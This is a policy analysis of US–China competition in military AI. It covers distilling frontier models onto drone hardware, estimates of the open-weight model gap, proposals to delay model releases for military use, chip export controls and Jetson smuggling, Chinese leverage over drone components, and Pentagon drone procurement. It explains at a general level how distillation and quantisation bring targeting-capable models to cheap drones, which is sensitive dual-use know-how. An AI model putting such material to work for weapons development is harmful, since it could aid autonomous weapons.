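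To catch up, a rival needs a model as good as the leader's, and that model can be enormous if it runs in a data centre. Putting the same ability on a drone is a separate job that takes more time. In December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,500 gigabytes, almost 190 times the memory of a Jetson Orin Nano.

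### Teaching a small model with a large one

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers write thousands of questions on their chosen task and send them to the teacher, usually through the interface its owner sells to programmers. They save the answers and any visible reasoning, throw out the bad answers, and train the student to reproduce the rest.

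During this training, the student reads a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives every possible next token a probability. The software looks up the probability p that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln p

If the student gave that token a 10 percent chance, the penalty is 2.3, compared with 0.1 at 90 percent. The software adjusts the student's parameters to lower the penalty and repeats this over millions of tokens, until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

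A student model learns much more when the teacher's answers include reasoning. The answer "decoy" only labels one picture, but an explanation that the object gives off no heat and has no vehicle tracks around it describes a method that also works on other pictures. With image models, developers who run the teacher themselves can also train the student on the teacher's full set of scores. From a score of 70 percent tank and 25 percent truck, the student can learn that the two look alike from this angle, information that the label "tank" alone does not contain.

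Chinese universities and companies have published many examples of using US AI models to train their own. Reuters collected these from more than 300 documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

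Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is cheap only if the model being trained is already very capable. In a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, researchers started with Meta's finished Llama model and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, compares that $600 with the $82,000 it cost to train Llama (Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*), but the project's $600 came on top of the $82,000.

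Quantisation, by contrast, keeps the same network but stores its parameters less precisely. Outsiders can't quantise a closed model because its owner keeps the parameters private. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, and the student can be any size.

Quantisation alone could not fit Kimi K3.1 Pro on a drone, because squeezing it into 4 gigabytes would leave about a hundredth of a bit for each parameter. Developers could instead distil it into a model with 8 billion parameters, then quantise that to 4 bits. The smaller model would lose most of the original's knowledge, so developers would have to choose which abilities to keep. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, describes distillation as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system" in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence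 systems* (2026).

### Eighty papers from Chinese military research

China's armed forces are interested in bringing frontier abilities to cheap hardware. In July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, had already analysed more than 60 of them. Reuters checked those and found about two dozen more cases with military links, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

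Two of the cases directly concern cheap hardware. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology described using distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse live video and support navigation and targeting after losing communications. In a 2026 study, the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

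Neither case shows that China copied these abilities from the United States. AsiaOne names no American teacher for either model, and the researchers may have shrunk a large model of their own. Where it does name the teacher, that model is old or small. For example, in a 2025 paper, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released about three years earlier, in 2022. The unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks, so that it could use a foreign model's abilities without depending on it.

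Papers are also weak evidence about weapons in service. A simulated sea battle doesn't test a recogniser against real spray on the lens or an enemy who has studied the system. Researchers tend to publish what worked, while armed forces have good reason to keep their best systems out of journals, so the review could overstate or understate what Chinese units have. Because the review looked for papers about distillation, it also can't show how much Chinese military AI relies on the method. The review is good evidence of intent, and so are the subsidies that ChinaTechNews.com reports Chinese governments give for AI that runs on drones and satellites.

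### Three months, seven months or nine

Four sources help estimate how long a rival needs to match a frontier model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI lists several estimates for different abilities in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 tests.

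The largest figure for Chinese models is a forecast by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Parekh (2026) reports it in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, drawing on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

| Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
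| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Forecast if distillation stops completely | 9 months, up from 3–6 |

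Much of the spread comes from what the tests cover. Open-weight models do better on general tests than at hacking or at judging a scene from photographs. The furniture test may be the closest of these to a drone's work, though it doesn't include camouflaged objects. Training on public test questions, deliberate or not, also inflates a model's score, which could explain why the gap roughly doubles on private questions.

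The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so an estimate made just after a release looks much smaller than an average over several months.

Even two indexes from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, can rank the same models differently. Raschka used one that put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the other, Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

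The nine-month figure is the DeepSeek researchers' guess about what would happen if they and their competitors could no longer learn from American models at all. Their estimate of three to six months is more useful as evidence about the present, and it agrees fairly well with the measurements.

These comparisons exclude models that companies have built but not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 also came from unreleased models. A government with access to such models could have a longer lead than the public figures suggest.

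### From a download to a working drone

Frontier abilities reach consumer graphics cards sooner than they reach most drones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on such a card matched frontier performance within a year. But the best of these cards draw hundreds of watts, more than the small quadcopter in the earlier example needs to fly. GovAI's estimate of one to three years for most drones, which depends mainly on memory, is therefore more relevant to cheap weapons.

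A model that fits into a device's memory may still fail to run on it. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small open-weight models on questions about drone missions. Four models built for choosing between options all did well without extra training, and the best answered 77.65 percent of the questions correctly. But when the researchers moved the four to a drone's computer, three of them answered none of the questions, each for a different reason unrelated to its size. In a separate comparison, a model ran 12 to 17 times slower on the drone's computer than on a Mac and gave some different answers.

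A narrow skill can reach cheap hardware much faster than a broad set of abilities, because the small model needs to retain so little. For example, a frontier model could label drone footage, and developers could train a small recogniser on the labels. Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage, which contain 180 million images at one every ten seconds. A large cluster could divide the labelling among thousands of chips. The finished recogniser might need only 10 megabytes. It would also inherit the frontier model's mistakes, so if that model labelled a tank under a net as a bush, the drone would too. A stronger frontier model would therefore help only if it recognised things in the footage that a rival's model missed.

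### Elbaum's plan to buy time

Elbaum thinks distillation is eroding an advantage the Pentagon has come to rely on. Systems such as Maven are built around commercial frontier models, so he thinks American military superiority now comes from having better models. The Pentagon runs its copies on closed, classified networks, but the companies sell much the same models to the public. A rival can therefore distill the public version without breaking into any network, and may finish before the Pentagon has built the original into its own systems.

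Elbaum proposes giving the armed forces a head start. Staff from the Pentagon's AI office would work inside the leading laboratories and watch for major advances months before release. When they found one, the National Security Council could give the model a "strategic overmatch" designation, and the company would delay the public release while the military used it. The government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" to cover lost sales. An executive order already lets federal agencies see some models up to 30 days early, but Elbaum wants a window of months.

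The Pentagon would use that time to train the model further on recent data from the region where it expects to fight. Frequent updates can break things that used to work, so Elbaum also wants automatic tests that block any update that makes the system worse at an essential task.

The value of such a window depends on how fast each side can put a model to use:

lead in the field = exclusive window + copying time + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

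If the window lasts three months, a rival needs four more months to copy the model, and each side takes six months to field it, the United States leads by seven months. If the United States takes 18 months to field the model and the rival still takes six, the rival has it in service five months before the United States does. Each month cut from the Pentagon's fielding time adds as much to the lead as another month of secrecy, and doesn't require a company to give up any sales.

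Elbaum anticipates the objection that a rival could copy a new model by sending it hundreds of thousands of questions within days of its release. He replies that companies bring out new models every four to six months, so the United States would already have the next one by the time the copy was ready. This reply holds for contests in which the better model wins, such as deceiving an enemy's analysts, but is less convincing where an older model is good enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. It did so despite being six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

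The plan also needs every leading American laboratory to cooperate. If one company holds back a model while another releases a similar one, a foreign rival can learn from the released model. Elbaum admits that such fierce competitors would find it hard to agree. A delay would also hurt the public, because companies and hospitals could not use the withheld model to find flaws in their own software.

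### Copying needs an original

A model trained only on another model's answers is unlikely to surpass it. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If Chinese companies depend on it as much as Elbaum believes, the country with the most frontier compute determines how fast both countries advance, and it can lengthen its lead by making its models harder to copy.

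People close to the industry disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Elbaum reasons that China could hardly have caught up so fast by trial and error, since it has about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing and the United States has roughly three-quarters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3, the model behind K3.1 Pro, by distillation.

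Events since September provide a rough test. Parekh writes that Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively that month. According to Chinese researchers, the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

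That supports the view that copying matters a lot. But the same company released GLM-5.4 that month, with a quarter as many parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Chinese engineers can make up some of the loss on their own. Z.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell models, so Z.AI's claim is no more neutral than the other two companies' complaints about copying.

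The safeguards are also hard to enforce. Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, 2026, through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which an enthusiastic customer might match. One permissive company can also undo the others' efforts. After other companies cracked down, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

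In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Schaeffer and tilmanr (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, in order to work out what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies slowed down. The distinction also matters for military planning, because a six-month gap kept that small by copying could widen once the copying stops, while one kept that small by Chinese engineering would stay the same or shrink.

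### American models that cannot go to war

The best American models may never run on American drones. GovAI points out that the leading US companies keep their parameters private, so drone developers cannot train the models further on military data. The companies have also put little effort into making the models run efficiently outside data centres. They may refuse to allow the models in a combat zone, where an enemy could recover a crashed drone and copy the parameters from its memory.

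Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best are Chinese. GovAI warns that the US military may have to choose between Chinese models and weaker American ones. A Chinese model could contain hidden weaknesses that its makers know how to exploit, and inspectors could not be sure of finding them among billions of parameters.

By Raschka's measure, developers who avoid Chinese models are about three months further behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Ergo is far too large for a drone. Drone developers have to compare models at least a hundred times smaller, and those could rank quite differently.

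GovAI wants the American companies to consider giving vetted defence firms access to their coding tools with fewer restrictions, and building models for the military that run on limited hardware. It accepts that there are good reasons to worry about speeding up autonomous weapons. The companies could also let those firms distil a closed model into a small one for a particular task, as they accuse Chinese developers of doing in secret. Anyone who recovered a crashed drone would then get only the small model. But the company would have to agree to its model being used to make a weapon, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses shows that this is far from certain.

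## Which hardware can be kept from a rival

A rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it, and a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can stop the transfer of a file. The United States can withhold many advanced accelerators from China, but has had little success keeping edge modules out of Russian weapons. China can cut off the supply of motors, batteries and magnets used in cheap drones.

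### How the rules measure a chip

US rules give each chip a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Including the number of bits in the score lets officials compare chips that work at different levels of precision. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Nvidia's higher figure of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Without that shortcut, the figure is 1,979 trillion, which gives the same score.

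The main threshold in the October 2023 rule was a score of 4,800. By the same method, the largest Jetson Orin scores only about 1,100. The rule also used performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, because otherwise a company could replace one large chip with several small ones that each fell under the threshold.

Officials added these tests because Nvidia kept designing chips to pass the existing ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). After the 2022 rule stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China, Nvidia slowed the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When the 2023 rule covered those chips too, Nvidia offered the H20, which calculated more slowly but kept the fast memory that inference needs.

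The rule that opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 therefore set limits of 21,000 on the score and 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory bandwidth. The table compares four chips with these limits. The Jetson scores are calculated from Nvidia's figures.

| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth | Sales to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
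| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| Jetson AGX Orin | About 1,100 | 204.8 GB/s | Open civilian sale |
| Jetson Orin Nano | About 270 | 102 GB/s | Open civilian sale |

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. It sorted countries into three tiers: the United States and 18 partners could buy freely, most others faced limits on their total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but did not remove most of it from the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

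The new administration first required a licence for the H20, then approved its sale to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200 and AMD's MI325X, this time for 25 percent. The implementing rule capped exports of each model at half the number sold for use in the United States. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the rule would allow exports of up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

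IAPS called that about two years of Chinese chip production. It relied on an estimate that China makes 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the H200's generation a year, so the true figure could be between a year and a half and four years, and even a year and a half of production would be a large addition.

China wanted fewer of these chips than American critics feared. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had a US license for up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese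 government would rather create demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Sales then rose quickly. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from this generation in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. At $30,000 per chip, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of the fee, those sales would be about 80,000 chips, roughly as many as China makes in a quarter.

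### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which export controls on physical chips did not cover. The Singapore company Megaspeed provides them with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China too (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

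A rule on rented computing that took effect on November 19 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips across several buildings. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.

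Congress may tighten export controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and press allies to do the same. The Chip Security Act would make exporters track chips or check that they are still where they should be.

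None of these is law yet, and the tracking could be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections as one option. If a buyer knows when the inspectors are coming, it can move smuggled chips beforehand. That version also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

At the end of 2026, sales of Nvidia's best chips to China are banned. H200 sales are legally possible but have stopped in practice, and someone must obtain a licence before Chinese companies can rent a large new foreign cluster.

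### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that hardware can be kept from a rival comes from chip manufacturing. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that export controls appear to have significantly affected China's chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is barred from selling China its most advanced machines for printing circuits, which should in principle keep Chinese factories from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes. But CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* warns that the controls also led China to redouble its subsidised development, which could eventually produce a breakthrough.

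It is harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI models, which remain only months behind American ones. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. If so, the small gap reflects what Chinese companies can do when they get around the controls. Tighter rules might widen it, since the trouble these companies took to use Blackwells suggests that domestic chips were a poor substitute. Even if the gap were wider in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the new rule was the cause, because American companies began policing distillation just before the rule took effect.

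There is little direct evidence either way for military AI. In his Modern War Institute article, Dotterrer calls the controls porous and politically short-lived, and argues that China's military advantage is an institutional system that quickly puts civilian technology into service. He notes that when the White House approved the H200, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of the same generation. These are reasons to doubt the controls, but he does not measure what Chinese forces would have built without them.

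Controls can probably do little to stop military projects of moderate size. If the Chinese military needed the equivalent of 10,000 H200s, that would be about 4 percent of a year's Chinese production, even at the lowest estimate, and the government could give the military priority over civilian buyers. The recognition models on drones need far less. A chip shortage would probably hurt companies training frontier models first, and the military only later, if it had hoped to use those models.

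Keeping chips from China's military while selling them to Chinese companies is even harder. The January rule makes buyers promise not to give military users remote access, but the US government might not detect a violation, and IAPS thinks it has almost no leverage once the chips are in China.

Blacklisting a military buyer has not always stopped sales to it. The US government listed China's National University of Defence Technology in 2015. The American company Cadence later admitted selling it chip-design software between 2015 and 2021, and paid about $213 million in penalties. The university later distilled an AI model for use on drones.

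### Jetsons and the resale market

A Jetson is much easier to smuggle than a cluster of accelerators. The module is smaller than a bank card and is useful on its own, even without an internet connection.

The modules would also cost little in total. If Russia launched 50 V2U drones a day, the top of the reported range, it would need about 18,000 modules a year. At the Orin Nano's price of $399, they would cost $7.3 million. The same money would buy about 240 H200s, less than a third of the number that triggers the new rule on remote access.

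After Ukraine found a Jetson Orin NX in a Russian missile, Nvidia said it sells Jetsons to students, developers and start-ups, does not offer them in Russia and does not design them for military use. According to HotHardware, the company added that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels" and that it cannot track products after sale. It promised to act against any customer that breaks US export rules.

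Nvidia's account is plausible, but "pre-owned" may be misleading for this module. Ukrainian intelligence found markings showing that a factory had packaged it in October 2025, years after the United States restricted such exports to Russia. A module that new may have gone from a distributor to a reseller and on to Russia without ever being used.

Each step in such a chain can look ordinary. Jetsons are sold openly in China and many other countries, so the first buyer may need no licence and may not know where the module will end up. US law also limits the liability of a seller that did not know the end use. Investigators who recover a serial number can ask Nvidia who first bought the module, but that buyer may have sold it for cash to someone who sold it again.

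Tracking is more practical for data-centre accelerators than for modules such as the Jetson, because a data centre has a permanent address and a network connection. Nvidia announced in late November that foreign companies renting out AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track their processors for US government audits. A similar check on a Jetson would fail as soon as someone used the module offline, and requiring it to stay online would make it useless for many honest customers.

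Stricter sales checks could still make Jetsons more expensive in Russia or delay a large order. They would also burden Ukrainian workshops that buy the same part.

GovAI finds that the United States leads in chips for onboard autonomy but warns that its leverage is not guaranteed. Drone makers currently prefer Nvidia's Jetsons, though the manufacturers of several competing products claim more peak computing power, better efficiency or a lower price. A drone maker who switched would have to adapt its software. But the best chip for a drone is the one that works most efficiently within the drone's limits on weight and power, so a rival does not have to beat Nvidia on raw speed.

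How much the United States could gain by cutting off a rival's supply of Jetsons depends on the model a drone has to run. A 10-megabyte recogniser can run on many weaker chips, so losing the Jetson would be only an inconvenience. Substitutes would be harder to find for a drone that runs a vision-language model. American leverage may therefore grow if drones come to rely on larger models and Nvidia keeps its lead.

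### Parts that China can withhold

China has the stronger position in the drone's other parts. It makes more than 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into drone motors, and about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. It is also the main source of the small motors and cameras that hobbyists and drone workshops buy. Ukrainian manufacturers and many American ones have long depended on these parts.

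The Chinese government has already used this position. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for some drones and certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radios. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had supplied Ukraine and sold drones to Taiwan. The sanctions cut Skydio off from its only battery supplier, so the company had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months.

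China could put similar pressure on Russia, which also buys Chinese parts. China probably has more power over both armies' small drones than the United States does.

Mature-node chips are a less immediate problem because most still come from outside China. China makes about a third of the world's supply, with the help of more than $150 billion in state funding, according to the legislative news site Legis1. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, calls these chips a likely future vulnerability because Chinese expansion could drive competitors out of business. Silverado (2026) reports that China accounted for about 37 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2025 and kept adding capacity for mature-node chips.

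Armed forces would have difficulty noticing such a shift. Stewart (2025) told the same commission that the US military gets most of its electronics from commercial suppliers, many of them foreign, though she was quoting a 2016 report. Chinese chips can also arrive inside circuit boards and finished devices, so the buyer of a radio or flight controller may never see them.

The United States has been cautious with tariffs, its main remedy. It already charges a 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips. In December 2025 it decided to add another, but set the rate at zero until June 23, 2027, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). Kilcrease and Gertz want to combine tariffs on China with binding agreements among US partners, so that factories outside China have a large enough market to survive.

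Replacing Chinese parts would also raise the price of drones. If parts from other suppliers added 30 percent to the price of a $400 drone, a fixed budget would buy 23 percent fewer. That would make the force 23 percent weaker under Lanchester's linear law and 41 percent weaker under the square law. Securing its supplies would therefore weaken a country that wants to win with numbers, although running out of motors during a war would weaken it more.

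### Control the best chips or secure the cheap parts?

Some officials and analysts conclude that the United States should concentrate on frontier chips, because it can control them. In *Export Control Loopholes*, McGuire (2025), a former White House official, called controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment one of the most powerful tools in the competition with China. Others see the supply of cheap parts as more urgent, because China can do the most damage there.

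A government can both refuse to sell accelerators and pay for a motor factory. The two policies overlap in chipmaking equipment. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposes country-wide limits on exporting machines to China for making both advanced and older chips. This could slow China's progress in advanced chips and its growing dominance in older ones. Allies would bear part of the cost, since the Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

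American dependence on cheap Chinese magnets weakened a US control on advanced technology when the two governments bargained. In 2025 the United States told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies.

The same pressure was visible in November 2026, when China threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule and its pause on a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire late in the month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Germanium goes into the lenses of thermal cameras, which drones use at night. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump and President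 Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Securing a supply of cheap parts would therefore make the chip controls easier to keep. But a chip ban can take effect in a day, while a new magnet industry takes years to build. If a government tightens the controls first, it invites retaliation while its supply of parts is still exposed.

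Stockpiles could cover part of that period. Four million quadcopters, about what Ukraine can build in a year, need 16 million motors. If each motor contains 5 grams of magnets, the total is 80 tonnes, or about four truckloads. Motors and microcontrollers keep for years in a warehouse, but batteries slowly lose capacity, so a government would need working battery factories sooner.

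## What armed forces buy and what they manage to field

A government's purchases are some evidence of which hardware it believes in, but governments also buy equipment to protect jobs. Steckler notes that both American parties have lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled warship whose construction employs thousands. Deliveries are better evidence than purchases of what holds a force back. The United States publishes enough about its drone programmes to compare plans with results.

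### Replicator

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a programme to give US forces several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, one-way attack drones that had performed poorly in Ukraine. Each cost roughly $100,000, about 250 times the price of the $400 drones common there.

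Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy caused much of the programme's shortfall. Replicator had no budget of its own. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, presented this as a way to avoid new bureaucracy, but the money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of the officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its explosive. Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing. The Switchblade already existed, so the shortfall was not due to a lack of invention.

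### From 340,000 drones to 200,000

The Trump administration's Drone Dominance programme has its own budget and buys through competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the entrants' drones and the best-scoring companies win orders. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the original plan to spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 small attack drones. Over four rounds, orders would rise from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300.

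The target soon shrank. Early in 2026 West (2026), who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told senators that he intended to buy over 200,000 drones by January 2028. In June the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) gave a similar total, a budget of $1.1 billion and a final price of about $3,000. (The War Department is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

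Deliveries are late as well. The eleven winners of the first Gauntlet had two and a half months to deliver half their drones and another two months to deliver the rest. More than five months after the competition, the programme's website showed that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered had been delivered, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026). Only three companies had delivered their full orders, and inspectors had not yet accepted any of the 2,000 drones from one of them. The likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries and other parts from outside China. The Pentagon had expected such a shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. It plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’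 for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, by Steckler's figures. At that rate, the 13,440 drones would last a day and a half, and 200,000 would last about three weeks.

A partnership between the British company Skycutter and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall scored highest in the first Gauntlet. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), a Skycutter representative says that SkyFall makes a drone every 23 seconds. At that rate, SkyFall would fill the whole order for 22,320 drones in six days. However, the partners had to redesign the drone without Chinese parts to enter the Gauntlet, and the new version may take longer to build.

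The War Department describes the drones it wants as AI-enabled, but the first results suggest that the programme relies mostly on large numbers of drones. A pilot can control the winning drone over a fibre-optic cable, so it does not need AI to resist jamming.

### Fifty billion dollars and Congress

In its 2027 budget, the Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of it, $54.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests such systems and received $225.9 million the year before. A short market-news item, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, reports that all but $1 billion of the office's requested money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party with a narrow Senate majority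 pass a budget bill without the other party's votes.

On October 14, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. He wanted hundreds of thousands of one-way attack weapons this year and millions in later years. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, cautions that this may or may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in the budget request, so nobody should add the two. She also breaks down the $53.6 billion:

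| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Countering enemy unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy unmanned systems. The item most clearly about AI, which would help machines work together, is one of the smallest.

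Congress has so far refused to provide money on this scale. In June, the senior Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins doubted that a reconciliation bill with defence money would pass (Insinna 2026, *'Not an option'*). By November 19, House Republicans thought the Senate's $350 billion package could not pass without spending cuts (Santaliz 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Four days later, the Democratic senator Chris Coons said Congress had run out of time to pass it (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

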